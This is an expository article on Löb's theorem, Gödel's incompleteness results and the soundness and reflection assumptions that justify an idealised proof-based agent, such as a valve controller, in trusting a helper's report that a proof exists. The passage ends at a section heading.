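# Soundness assumptions beyond consistency in agents that trust their own proofs

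## Formal proof, arithmetic and Löb's theorem

In one idealised design for an artificial agent, the agent may take an action only after it has derived a particular sentence in a formal system of logic. The design is only as reliable as the system, which can be trusted to different degrees. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. It is sound if everything it proves about the natural numbers is true. Other assumptions, such as Σ1-soundness and ω-consistency, fall between these two in strength and justify different conclusions. The mathematics goes back to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 and to a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955, which limits what a formal system can prove about the correctness of its own proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff raised the problem for agents in a 2013 draft, and logicians and AI researchers have since worked on it.

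Suppose a machine controls a valve and may open it only after proving the sentence "opening is safe", which we will call A. To save time, the machine runs a helper program that searches for proofs from the same axioms by the same rules. The helper reports that it has found a proof of A but does not send the proof. The machine has checked the helper's code and can prove that the helper never reports a proof it hasn't found. What may the machine now conclude?

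It may conclude that a proof of A exists, but not A itself, so the valve stays shut. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a general version of this situation, adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Weaver finds that nothing less than a line-by-line account of the proof from the helper would be enough. Fetching and checking the proof is acceptable when it is short, but Weaver also describes a machine that has only a brief argument that a proof of A exists. The proof itself is astronomically long, so the machine has no written-out proof to fetch.

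A person would infer "A" from "there is a correct proof of A" without noticing the step. The machine cannot make this inference, and explaining why requires looking at exactly what the two sentences are.

### Theories and coded proofs

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference that an algorithm can recognise. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule, so a computer can check whether a given list is a proof. The notation T ⊢ A means that the theory T has a proof of A.

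The standard theory for reasoning about whole numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has symbols for zero, successor, addition, multiplication and equality, and the usual logical vocabulary. A few axioms fix the basic behaviour of the operations. The rest come from the induction scheme, which has one axiom for each formula φ: if φ holds of 0, and if φ holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out, an algorithm can check whether a given sentence is one of them. From here on, the base theory T is PA or some extension of PA whose axioms an algorithm can recognise.

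Arithmetic can express statements about programs and proofs as well as numbers. A program is a finite text and the contents of a memory are a finite string, so numbers can code both, and "after 500 steps the pressure register holds more than 80" becomes a statement about numbers. Gödel coded the theory itself in the same way, assigning a number to each symbol, then to each sequence of symbols, then to each sequence of formulas. Since checking a proof is mechanical, there is an arithmetical formula Proof(p, x) which is true exactly when p codes a proof in T of the formula with code x. For any two particular numbers, T proves either that they stand in this relation or that they do not, because a finite calculation settles the question.

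The provability predicate follows at once. Write ⌜A⌝ for the numeral of A's code. Then □A abbreviates the sentence

∃p Proof(p, ⌜A⌝),

For a theory T, □A is the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of A in T". As *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, notes, A itself does not occur inside □A, only a numeral does. So nothing in ordinary logic links the truth of □A to the truth of A. If ⊥ is a fixed false sentence such as 0 = 1, then the arithmetical sentence ¬□⊥, or Con(T) for short, expresses the consistency of T.

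T ⊢ A and □A are easy to confuse. T ⊢ A is a fact about T, stated from outside T, while □A is a sentence in T's own language, which T may prove, refute or leave undecided. In the valve case, the machine has proved □A, but its instructions require A.

### Standard and nonstandard numbers

The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on form the standard model of arithmetic, and "true" without qualification means true of them. The axioms of PA also hold in other structures. Suppose we add to PA a new name c and the infinitely many axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, .... Any finitely many of these new axioms hold in the standard model if c names a large enough number. The compactness theorem of first-order logic guarantees a model for any set of axioms whose finite subsets all have models, so some structure satisfies PA and all the new axioms. In that structure, c is larger than every ordinary number. Such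 elements are called nonstandard numbers, and no set of axioms that an algorithm can recognise excludes them.

Nonstandard models matter here because the quantifier ∃p in □A ranges over every element of the model. In a nonstandard model, □A can hold because some nonstandard p satisfies the formula Proof(p, ⌜A⌝), even though p doesn't correspond to any list of formulas that someone could write down or check. A theory proves only what holds in all its models, so T's theorems about provability must also hold in models that contain these spurious proofs.

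### Claims about programs

Logicians classify arithmetical sentences by the unbounded quantifiers that come before a mechanical check. The check may contain bounded quantifiers, such as "for every y below x", because a computer can test the finitely many cases. Three classes cover most of what an agent's designer would want to state.

| Class | Form | Example | What running the program can settle |
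|---|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | Some number passes the check | "The program eventually halts" | A long enough run confirms the claim if it is true |
| Π1 | Every number passes the check | "The program never issues a forbidden command" | A long enough run refutes the claim if it is false |
| Π2 | For every number x there is a number y such that the pair passes the check | "The program eventually answers every request" | No finite run need settle it either way |

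The sentence □A is Σ1, since it claims that some number passes the proof check. Con(T) is Π1.

T proves every true Σ1 sentence, a property called Σ1-completeness. Very little arithmetic is needed for this, and even R0, a very weak theory that Saitou and Noguchi (2026) use at one point in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, is enough. Apart from the laws of equality, R0's axioms give the correct sum and product of each pair of particular numbers, state that different numbers are unequal, and state for each n that the numbers below n are exactly 0, 1, …, n − 1. Suppose "some number passes the check" is true. Then a particular number passes, say 7. The axioms evaluate every term in the check, and the last group turns each bounded quantifier into a finite list of cases, which gives a proof that 7 passes. "Some number passes" then follows by logic.

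The converse can fail even if T is consistent. T might prove that a program halts when it actually runs forever, and no finite run would expose the error. Σ1-soundness is the assumption that T never does this.

### The derivability conditions

Everything that follows about □ depends on three facts. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave an awkward first version of them in 1939, and Löb's paper put them into nearly their present form.

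**D1.** If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A. A proof of A has some code p, so □A is a true Σ1 sentence, and T proves every true Σ1 sentence. D1 applies only to theorems of T, so it does not provide the implication A → □A, which would mean that whatever is true is provable.

**D2.** T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). A proof of A → B followed by a proof of A becomes a proof of B when B is added as the last line. This operation on codes is simple enough for T to verify that it always works.

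**D3.** T ⊢ □A → □□A. This is D1 formalized inside T, and it takes the most work to prove; the textbook chapter puts the full argument at about a dozen pages. The usual method is to show that T proves its own Σ1-completeness. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, does this in two steps. First, for any mechanical check, T proves that whenever a number x passes, the statement that this x passes is provable. Second, T proves that "some number passes" can be derived from "x passes". Together these give the theorem that if some number passes, then "some number passes" is provable. D3 is a special case because □A has the form "some number passes a check".

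D3 is the reason for starting from PA rather than a weaker theory. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, warns that the conditions, D3 in particular, may fail in Robinson arithmetic, which is roughly PA without induction.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's generalisation

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent, then T does not prove Con(T). Gödel only outlined the argument, and Hilbert and Bernays supplied the first detailed one. Saitou and Noguchi have since used the proof assistant Lean 4 to check a proof carried out entirely within arithmetic. It covers every consistent theory with mechanically recognisable axioms that contains IΣ1, the fragment of PA in which induction applies only to Σ1 formulas. Their development also includes Löb's theorem.

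This already settles one case for the valve machine. Con(T) is logically equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, "if a contradiction is provable, then it is true", so a consistent T cannot prove "if A is provable, then A" when A is a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, T cannot in general prove this implication for sensible sentences either, such as "opening is safe".

The theorem began as an answer to a puzzle. Gödel had constructed a sentence provably equivalent to its own unprovability, and it turned out to be unprovable. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite construction, a sentence H for which T ⊢ H ↔ □H. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, Löb's answer, that H is provable, came out of a much more general result:

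**Löb's theorem.** If T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.

The proof needs a sentence L such that T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → A). Its construction involves no circularity. Let sub(k, n) be the code of the formula one gets by taking the formula with code k and putting the numeral for n in place of the variable a. Now consider the formula "if the formula with code sub(a, a) is provable, then A". It has some code, f. Put f in place of a, and call the result L:

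"if the formula with code sub(f, f) is provable, then A".

By the definition of sub, the code of L is sub(f, f). T proves this equation, so it also proves that L is equivalent to □L → A. The diagonal lemma generalizes this construction to any formula in place of "if provable, then A".

Now assume T ⊢ □A → A. The derivation below is from the textbook chapter and uses L for the self-referential sentence. Each line is a theorem of T.

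| Line | Theorem of T | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → A) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | L → (□L → A) | Logic, from 1 |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → A)) | D1, from 2 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → A) | D2, from 3 |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □A) | D2, from 4 |
| 6 | □L → □□L | D3 |
| 7 | □L → □A | Logic, from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □A → A | The assumption |
| 9 | □L → A | Logic, from 7 and 8 |
| 10 | L | Logic, from 1 and 9 |
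| 11 | □L | D1, from 10 |
| 12 | A | Logic, from 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 assume nothing about A, so for any sentence A, T proves that if the corresponding L is provable then so is A. The assumption enters at line 8, where it allows the step from "A is provable" to "A". Line 9 is then exactly the right-hand side of the equivalence in line 1, so T proves L. By D1, T also proves that L is provable, which is the one premise still needed to derive A.

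Löb added, at his referee's suggestion, that the same reasoning produces a paradox in ordinary language. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A." If B is true, then A follows. That is what B asserts, so B is true, and therefore so is A. This argument would prove any sentence. The paradox does not arise in arithmetic because provability is weaker than truth. The informal argument moves from "B is true" to B without further assumptions, but the formal argument can move from □A to A only if T proves □A → A. If T does prove it, then T also proves A.

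The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial, since a theory that proves A also proves B → A for every sentence B. So T proves □A → A for exactly those sentences A that it proves. The valve machine can justify acting on its helper's report only if it could have proved "opening is safe" without the helper.

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is ⊥. If T proved Con(T), it would also prove the logically equivalent sentence □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove ⊥. A consistent T therefore does not prove Con(T).

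T can also prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form

□(□A → A) → □A.

Call this sentence S. By D2, □S implies □□(□A → A) → □□A. By D3, □(□A → A) implies □□(□A → A). So □S and □(□A → A) together yield □□A. By D2 again, □(□A → A) and □□A yield □A. T therefore proves □S → S, and Löb's theorem applied to S gives T ⊢ S. An agent that reasons in T can thus derive the obstacle for itself and for any other agent that it knows to use T.

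In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser devised a variant of the provability predicate that a designer might try instead. A sentence is Rosser-provable if it has a proof and no proof of its negation has a smaller code. When T is consistent, the Rosser-provable sentences are exactly the provable ones, and yet T proves that no contradiction is Rosser-provable, which resembles a proof of its own consistency. But if we write □ᴿ for the new predicate, a consistent T still cannot prove □ᴿφ → φ for every sentence φ. Take a sentence R for which T ⊢ R ↔ ¬□ᴿR. If T proved □ᴿR → R, it would prove that □ᴿR implies its own negation, hence ¬□ᴿR, hence R. Rosser showed that a consistent T does not prove R.

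### Each proof and all proofs

None of this makes T suspicious of particular proofs. Fix any number p, and T proves

Proof(p, ⌜A⌝) → A.

For each standard natural number p, T proves the conditional "if p codes a proof of A in T, then A". If p does code such a proof, T proves A and therefore the conditional. If it does not, T proves this by a finite calculation, and the conditional follows because its antecedent is false. But □A → A is equivalent to the single claim that the conditional holds for all p, and by Löb's theorem T proves that claim only if it proves A.

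Nonstandard numbers account for the difference. Suppose T does not prove A. By Löb's theorem, T does not prove □A → A either, so adding □A and ¬A to T gives a consistent theory, which has a model. In that model, A is false, but some p satisfies the formula for being a proof of A. This p is not an ordinary number, because for each ordinary number T proves by calculation that it does not code a proof of A. Grobner gives the case where A is 0 = 1, showing that every consistent T containing IΣ1 has a model in which some nonstandard number codes a proof of 0 = 1 but no ordinary number does.

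For PA, a single mechanical procedure can do the case-by-case checking. Grobner describes one, developing an idea of the logician Sergei Artemov. It takes any derivation in PA, extracts the finitely many axioms the derivation uses, produces a proof in PA that those axioms are consistent, and concludes that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. Although the procedure works on every derivation, PA still does not prove the general statement "no derivation ends in 0 = 1".

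The valve machine is in the same position. If the helper sends the proof, the machine can check it, derive A and open the valve. If the helper reports only that a proof exists, the machine needs a guarantee that whatever T proves about the valve is true, including by proofs the machine has not seen. T can prove this guarantee only for sentences it can prove without it.

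## What each assumption lets an agent conclude

How strong a guarantee the valve machine is missing depends on the logical form of "opening is safe". If the sentence means "the pressure never exceeds 80", T can prove it when it is false only if T is inconsistent. But if it means "the pressure eventually returns to normal", T can prove it when it is false even if T is consistent. A designer therefore has to choose an assumption about T that fits the sentences the agent will act on.

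### The four assumptions in order

A designer makes each of these assumptions about T from outside T.

**Consistency.** T does not prove a contradiction.

**Σ1-soundness.** Every Σ1 sentence that T proves is true. If T proves that a program halts, it halts.

**ω-consistency** means that if T proves each of P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on for some property P, it does not also prove "some number lacks P".

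**Soundness.** Every arithmetical sentence that T proves is true.

Σ1-soundness is also called 1-consistency. Boolos (1985), in *1-Consistency and the Diamond*, credits the idea to the logician Georg Kreisel and defines it as ω-consistency with the property P restricted to mechanical checks. The two definitions are equivalent. Suppose T proves the false sentence "some number fails the check". Then every number passes, and T proves each of these passes by calculation, which is the pattern that 1-consistency forbids. Conversely, suppose T proves that 0, 1, 2 and so on all pass, and also that some number fails. If they do all pass, T has proved a false Σ1 sentence. If one of them fails, T also proves that by calculation, so T is inconsistent and proves every sentence, including the false Σ1 ones.

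For theories in the language of arithmetic, the assumptions are listed from weakest to strongest. A sound theory is ω-consistent, because P(0), P(1), P(2), … and "some number lacks P" cannot all be true. An ω-consistent theory is Σ1-sound, because ω-consistency rules out proving this combination for every property P, including properties that can be checked mechanically. A Σ1-sound theory is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves 0 = 1, which is a false Σ1 sentence.

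### What a proof guarantees

The table uses three more classes of sentence. A Σ2 sentence has the form "there is an x such that for every y the check passes". A Σ3 sentence has the form "there is an x such that for every y there is a z for which the check passes", and a Π3 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z the check passes".

| Assumption about T | Theorems that must be true | A claim this covers | A claim T might still prove falsely |
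|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Π1 | "The program never issues a forbidden command" | "The plan finishes" (Σ1) |
| Σ1-soundness | Σ1 and Π2 | "The plan finishes"; "every request gets an answer" | "From some point on the program makes no errors" (Σ2) |
| ω-consistency | Σ2 and Π3 | "From some point on the program makes no errors" | "Some setting of the program answers every request" (Σ3) |
| Soundness | All arithmetical sentences | All of these | None |

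For the consistency row, suppose T proves a false Π1 sentence, "every number passes the check". Then some number fails, say 7. T proves by calculation that 7 fails, but its theorem implies that 7 passes, so T is inconsistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same reasoning to show that Gödel's unprovable sentence is true when the system is consistent.

By definition, a Σ1-sound theory T proves no false Σ1 sentences, and it follows that T proves no false Π2 sentences either. If T proves the Π2 sentence "every request gets an answer", it also proves "request 0 gets an answer", "request 1 gets an answer" and so on. Each of these is a Σ1 sentence that T proves, so they are all true, and therefore the Π2 sentence is true. The same argument works at every level, so a theory that proves no false Σn sentence proves no false Πn+1 sentence. Kogure and Kurahashi (2025) use this argument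 in *Doubly partially conservative sentences* to get from Σ2 to Π3.

Salehi (2022), in *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption*, proves the ω-consistency row as a corollary of a more general theorem, but there is also a short direct argument. Suppose T proves the false sentence "for every x there is a y such that for every z the check passes". Then for some x, say 7, every y has a z for which the check fails. Let P(y) be the formula "for 7 and y, some z fails the check". Each of P(0), P(1), P(2), … is a true Σ1 sentence, so T proves all of them. But T also proves that P(y) is false for some y, by setting x to 7 in the original sentence, so T is ω-inconsistent. The row includes Σ2 because adding an unused "for every x" to the front of a Σ2 sentence makes it Π3.

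The soundness row is just the definition.

A designer can often use a weaker assumption by putting a specific number in the claim. "The plan finishes" is Σ1, but "the plan finishes within a million steps" can be settled by a single mechanical check, so consistency is enough to make a proof of it reliable. Similarly, specifying the step turns the Σ2 claim "from some point on the program makes no errors" into the Π1 claim "from step 5,000 on the program makes no errors." When there are infinitely many settings to choose from, the designer needs only consistency to rely on a proof in T that setting 12 never issues a forbidden command, but Σ1-soundness is not enough if T proves only that some setting never issues one.

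### When the agent has proved only that a proof exists

Suppose now that T ⊢ □A and nobody has the proof of A. Two inferences separate this theorem from the truth of A:

T ⊢ □A  ⟹  T ⊢ A  ⟹  A is true.

Inferring T ⊢ A from T ⊢ □A requires □A to be true, meaning that an ordinary number codes a proof of A. Since □A is Σ1, the Σ1-soundness of T is enough. Inferring that A is true from T ⊢ A requires T to be sound for the class of sentences that A belongs to. When A is Π1, Σ1 or Π2, Σ1-soundness justifies both inferences. When A is Σ2, the designer must assume that T proves no false Σ2 sentence, which also covers □A.

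An agent that has a proof of a Π1 sentence A, such as "the program never issues a forbidden command", needs only the consistency of its theory to conclude that A is true. Consistency is not enough if the agent has only a proof of □A. For example, the theory PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent if PA is, yet it proves that PA proves a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, it also proves □A for every sentence A, whether □ refers to PA or to the theory itself. So it proves both that there is a proof that opening the valve is safe and that there is a proof that opening it is unsafe, although no such pair of proofs exists.

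How the agent came to prove □A can also matter. The valve machine has checked its helper's code, and if the result is "whenever the helper reports a proof, the proof is in its memory at that moment", that is a Π1 sentence, so it is true if T is consistent. Since the helper has reported a proof, a finite proof was in its memory, and someone who trusts only the consistency of T can conclude that T ⊢ A. Weaver's machine has a brief argument that an astronomically long proof exists. Its designer has to assume Σ1-soundness unless the argument also gives a numerical bound N. With such a bound, the claim "a proof of A exists with a code below N" can be checked mechanically, however large N is, so consistency is enough.

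Σ1-soundness is also enough for longer chains of provability claims. If T ⊢ □□A, then Σ1-soundness gives T ⊢ □A, and applying it again gives T ⊢ A. Boolos notes that, for PA, assuming Σ1-soundness settles the truth of every sentence built from 0 = 1 with logical connectives and the provability predicate. Assuming only consistency does not settle all of them. PA and PA + ¬Con(PA) are both consistent, but the second proves its own inconsistency, so "it is provable that a contradiction is provable" is true of that theory and false of PA.

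### Theories that separate the assumptions

Each assumption in the list is strictly stronger than the one before it. For each consecutive pair, a specific theory satisfies the weaker assumption but not the stronger one. These examples assume that PA is sound.

**Consistent but not Σ1-sound.** Gödel's second theorem shows that PA does not prove Con(PA), so PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent. Consider a program that checks every proof in PA, one by one, and halts if it finds a contradiction. It runs forever, but PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that it halts. For each number k, the theory also correctly proves that the program is still running after k steps. An agent that relied on this theory and waited for the program to halt would wait forever, and nothing it saw would contradict its theorem.

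A true Π1 sentence could expose the error. If the agent learned that PA is consistent and added this as an axiom, its theory would become inconsistent. Boolos proves that an extension of PA by one sentence is Σ1-sound if and only if it is consistent with every true Π1 sentence. If the theory proves a false Σ1 sentence, the negation of that sentence is a true Π1 sentence that contradicts the theory. Conversely, if a true Π1 sentence contradicts the theory, the theory proves that sentence's negation, which is a false Σ1 sentence.

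A theory can be Σ1-sound but not ω-consistent. For n at least 1, let IΣn be the fragment of PA with induction only for Σn formulas. Adding a single induction axiom, for some formula φ, turns IΣn into IΣn+1. Call this axiom Ind. Then IΣn + ¬Ind is Σ1-sound but not ω-consistent. To see the ω-inconsistency, let P(x) be the formula "if φ holds of 0, and passes from each number to the next, then φ holds of x". Logic alone proves P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on, since each number is finitely many steps from 0. But ¬Ind implies that P fails for some number. As Salehi points out, denying an induction axiom always produces an ω-inconsistency in this way.

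The theory is nevertheless Σ1-sound. If it proved a false Σ1 sentence σ, then IΣn + ¬σ would prove Ind and hence everything that IΣn+1 proves, including that every Σ1 theorem of IΣn is true. So IΣn + ¬σ would prove that IΣn does not prove σ, which is equivalent to the consistency of IΣn + ¬σ. This would contradict Gödel's second theorem, because IΣn + ¬σ has only true axioms and is therefore consistent.

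An agent whose base theory extends PA cannot be using IΣn + ¬Ind, since PA contains every induction axiom. One of Kogure and Kurahashi's constructions covers such agents. Its simplest case adds to PA the false axiom "PA proves some false Σ1 sentence". Every Π2 sentence that the new theory proves is already a theorem of PA, so its theorems about halting and about answering requests are all true. But for each number p, PA proves "if p codes a proof in PA of a Σ1 sentence, that sentence is true", while the added axiom implies that some p is an exception. The new theory therefore proves the false Σ2 sentence that some program runs forever even though PA proves that it halts.

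Salehi shows that stronger soundness assumptions of the same type do not guarantee ω-consistency, since for every m there is an ω-inconsistent theory that proves no false Σm sentence. The construction starts from a true sentence "every number has Q", where Q is a Σm formula and the sentence does not follow from the base theory even with all true Πm sentences as extra axioms. The new theory adds to the base theory the axioms Q(0), Q(1), Q(2), … and "some number lacks Q".

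**ω-consistent but not sound.** The example here is PA together with the axiom "PA is not ω-consistent". The argument that it works goes back to Kreisel in 1955, and Salehi sets it out as follows. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence κ for which PA proves

κ ↔ "PA + κ is not ω-consistent".

This κ is a Σ3 sentence. The argument also needs the lemma that if T is ω-consistent and σ is a true Σ3 sentence, then T + σ is ω-consistent. T + ¬σ proves the false Π3 sentence ¬σ, so by the table it is ω-inconsistent through some property β. If T + σ were also ω-inconsistent, through a property α, then T would be ω-inconsistent through the property "if σ then α(x), and if not σ then β(x)".

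If κ were true, PA + κ would be ω-consistent by the lemma, which contradicts κ. So κ is false, and PA + κ is therefore ω-consistent despite having a false axiom. Salehi also shows that PA proves κ equivalent to "PA is not ω-consistent", so the example is the theory we started with. An agent that used this theory would be right about every claim of the first four kinds in the table but could still be wrong about a Σ3 claim. Adding the true Π3 sentence ¬κ would also make its theory inconsistent.

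ω-consistency therefore does not sit at any one level of a scale that runs from Σ1-soundness through Σ2-soundness and Σ3-soundness up to full soundness. It implies Σ2-soundness, but it does not imply Σ3-soundness, and no Σm-soundness implies it.

PA remains consistent if we add the false claim that PA is inconsistent, Σ1-sound if we add the false claim that PA is not Σ1-sound, and ω-consistent if we add the false claim that PA is not ω-consistent. Boolos explains why Σ1-soundness behaves like consistency here. A sentence is 1-provable if PA proves it with the help of some true Π1 sentence. 1-provability satisfies counterparts of D1, D2 and D3, so it has its own version of Löb's theorem, and a parallel treatment works for ω-consistency. Stating consistency takes a Π1 sentence, while Σ1-soundness takes a Π2 sentence and ω-consistency a Π3 sentence. If T is inconsistent, a long enough search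 will find a contradiction, but no comparable search is sure to expose a failure of Σ1-soundness, because that would require recognising that a program will never halt.

### An ω-inconsistent theory with no false arithmetic

If we add a new name c to the language of PA, along with the axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on, the resulting theory is ω-inconsistent. It proves that some number equals c, since c equals itself, but it also proves of each ordinary number that it does not equal c. Yet every sentence it proves in the original language of arithmetic is true. Any proof of such a sentence uses only finitely many of the new axioms, so replacing c throughout with an ordinary number they don't mention gives a proof in PA.

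Soundness therefore implies ω-consistency only when T has no vocabulary beyond arithmetic. This matters for agents because a designer may well add names, such as one for a deadline the agent does not yet know. If the axioms rule out each particular number as the deadline, the theory is ω-inconsistent, but its theorems about what programs do, stated without the new name, are as reliable as those of PA. Theorems that mention the deadline may be unreliable.

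The example also shows that the union of a growing sequence of ω-consistent theories can fail to be ω-consistent. The theory with only the axioms c ≠ 0, …, c ≠ k is ω-consistent, because if c stands for k + 1, everything the theory proves is true of the ordinary numbers. The union of these theories over all k is not ω-consistent. Salehi gives another example that stays within the language of arithmetic. Consistency and Σn-soundness do carry over to the union, because any proof in the union uses only finitely many axioms and so is already a proof in one of the theories.

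### Gödel's assumption and Rosser's improvement

Gödel's 1931 paper opens by sketching a proof of the first incompleteness theorem that assumes soundness. The full proof replaces this assumption with ω-consistency, which Gödel called "purely formal and much weaker". It is purely formal because it concerns only which sentences the system proves. Zach, in *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme’*, describes how Gödel had already found that arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences but can define provability. Gödel did not show that ω-consistency is weaker than soundness. As far as Salehi knows, Kreisel's 1955 argument was the first proof of this in print.

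Let G be Gödel's sentence, for which T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. Gödel's proof needs ω-consistency only to show that T does not prove ¬G. Consistency is enough to show that T does not prove G, because a proof of G would give T ⊢ □G by D1 and also T ⊢ ¬□G. If T proved ¬G, it would also prove □G, the statement that some number codes a proof of G. But no number does, and T proves this by calculation for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, so T would be ω-inconsistent. Consistency alone does not rule this out, since a consistent T can prove that a proof of G exists when there is none.

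Kreisel observed that Σ1-soundness is enough, because the property "x does not code a proof of G" can be checked mechanically. Kolmakov (2019) notes in *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* that modern statements of the theorem often assume Σ1-soundness for this reason. Gödel's paper mentions an even weaker condition, that T + Con(T) be consistent.

Rosser's 1936 proof assumes only that T is consistent. It replaces G with the sentence R built earlier from Rosser-provability, for which T ⊢ R ↔ ¬□ᴿR. A proof of R counts for □ᴿR only if it precedes every proof of ¬R.

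Suppose T proves R, and let p code the proof. Since T is consistent, no number below p codes a proof of ¬R, and T proves this because there are only finitely many cases. So T proves □ᴿR, and hence ¬R, which contradicts its consistency. Suppose instead that T proves ¬R, and let q code the proof. Then no number up to q codes a proof of R, and T proves this in the same way. T therefore proves that any proof of R has a code larger than q. Since q codes a proof of ¬R, T proves that R is not Rosser-provable, and hence proves R, which is again a contradiction.

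Gödel's argument must consider infinitely many candidate proofs of G. In Rosser's argument, the proof of ¬R supplies a bound q, so only the finitely many candidates up to q need checking. As Zach notes, Rosser's result extended incompleteness to systems that are consistent but ω-inconsistent, which Gödel's theorem had left open.

Rosser proved, without assuming ω-consistency, that undecidable sentences exist, but his theorem does not let an agent that has proved □A conclude A. The theorem applies to PA + ¬Con(PA), which proves □A for every sentence A.

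### Smoryński's characterisation of ω-consistency

Craig Smoryński found an exact description of ω-consistency in terms of trust. Let RFN(T), the uniform reflection principle for T, be the collection of axioms

∀x (□φ(ẋ) → φ(x)),

one for each formula φ, where φ(ẋ) stands for φ with the numeral for x put in. Together these axioms express that whatever T proves is true. For a theory T that extends PA,

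T is ω-consistent ⟺ T + RFN(T) is Σ2-sound.

T is ω-consistent exactly when adding full trust in T to T produces no false Σ2 theorem. Equivalently, T + RFN(T) is consistent with all true Π2 sentences, because a theory is Σ2-sound exactly when it is consistent with those sentences.

Kogure and Kurahashi prove a version of this for each level of formula. Assume that T + RFN(T) is Σ2-sound and that T proves "some number lacks P". By reflection, if T proves P(x), then x has P. So T + RFN(T) proves "for some x, T does not prove P(x)". This sentence is Σ2, so it is true by the assumed soundness. Therefore T does not prove all of P(0), P(1), P(2), …, and T is ω-consistent.

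For the other direction, suppose T + RFN(T) proves a false Σ2 sentence, "some x has the Π1 property S". The proof uses finitely many reflection axioms, which can be combined into a single axiom for a formula ψ. Let C(w, z, x) be the condition that x lacks S and that if w codes a proof of ψ(z), then ψ(z) holds. T proves C for every particular triple. It proves that x lacks S because this is a true Σ1 sentence. It proves the second clause because either w codes a proof of ψ(z), in which case T proves ψ(z), or it doesn't, in which case T proves that it doesn't. But T also proves that some triple violates C, since otherwise the reflection axiom would hold and no x would have S, contradicting T's proof that the axiom implies some x has S. Since triples can be coded as single numbers, T is ω-inconsistent.

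Smoryński nevertheless wrote of ω-consistency, "I find this notion to be pointless", and Salehi agrees that one could do without it. There is a good case for this view when judging an agent's theorems, because every guarantee that the table credits to ω-consistency already follows from Σ2-soundness, which is easier to interpret and is preserved under unions. The characterisation is more useful to a designer who wants to know what happens when an agent's theory gains reflection axioms, which state that what it proves is true. PA + "PA proves some false Σ1 sentence" is Σ1-sound, but adding RFN of this theory makes it inconsistent, because reflection implies that the Σ1 theorems of PA are true. In contrast, PA + "PA is not ω-consistent" still proves no false Σ2 sentence after all its reflection axioms are added, even though some of them are false.

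## Adding trust as an axiom: reflection principles

The valve machine lacks the sentence □A → A. By Löb's theorem, T proves that sentence only if it proves A, but a designer who believes that T is sound can add the sentence to the machine's axioms. Logicians call such axioms reflection principles. They vary in strength, and the stronger ones are safe to add only if T meets stronger conditions.

### Local, uniform and partial reflection

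**Local reflection**, or Rfn(T), has one axiom for each sentence A:

□A → A.

**Uniform reflection** is the scheme RFN(T) from Smoryński's theorem, with one axiom for each formula A(x):

∀x (□A(ẋ) → A(x)).

In both schemes □ means provability in the original T, before the designer adds anything.

Let A(x) be "the program answers request x". Local reflection has a separate axiom for each request, while uniform reflection covers every request with a single axiom. Kolmakov gives an equivalent form of uniform reflection, ∀x □A(ẋ) → ∀x A(x), which means that if T proves every instance of a claim, the general claim is true.

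A designer can also restrict either scheme to one class of sentences. Arithmetic cannot define truth for all of its own sentences, so the full scheme RFN(T) only approximates the statement "T is sound", one formula at a time. But for any fixed n, arithmetic can define truth for the Σn sentences or the Πn sentences, as Łełyk and Walsh (2025) explain in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*. The single axiom "every Σn sentence that T proves is true" can then replace the whole uniform scheme restricted to Σn formulas.

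**Reflection for Π1 sentences is equivalent to consistency.** The false sentence ⊥ counts as Π1, and reflection for it is □⊥ → ⊥, which is Con(T). Conversely, the earlier argument that a consistent theory proves no false Π1 sentence can be formalized in T. This works for all Π1 sentences at once, so the local and uniform versions coincide here. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) notes that a theory much weaker than PA proves the equivalence for a restricted form of Π1 sentence.

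**Uniform reflection for Σ1 sentences expresses Σ1-soundness.** A program can take any proof in T that another program halts, and then run that other program until it halts. The axiom is the Π2 claim that this procedure always finishes. Łełyk and Walsh note that even a weak theory proves the axiom equivalent to uniform reflection for Π2 sentences, so an agent that has the axiom can also trust proofs in T that a program answers every request.

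If T is Σ1-sound, adding local reflection for every sentence is still not enough to prove that T is Σ1-sound. Solomon Feferman showed that T and the true Π1 sentences together prove every local reflection axiom, and Kolmakov gives the short argument. If T proves A, then T proves □A → A. If T does not prove A, then ¬□A is a true Π1 sentence, and it implies □A → A. But by the version of Löb's theorem for 1-provability, T and the true Π1 sentences together do not prove that T is Σ1-sound, so T and the local axioms do not prove it either. An agent with local reflection can act on its helper's report about any particular program, but it cannot prove that the helper's reports about halting are always right.

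### The rule and the axiom

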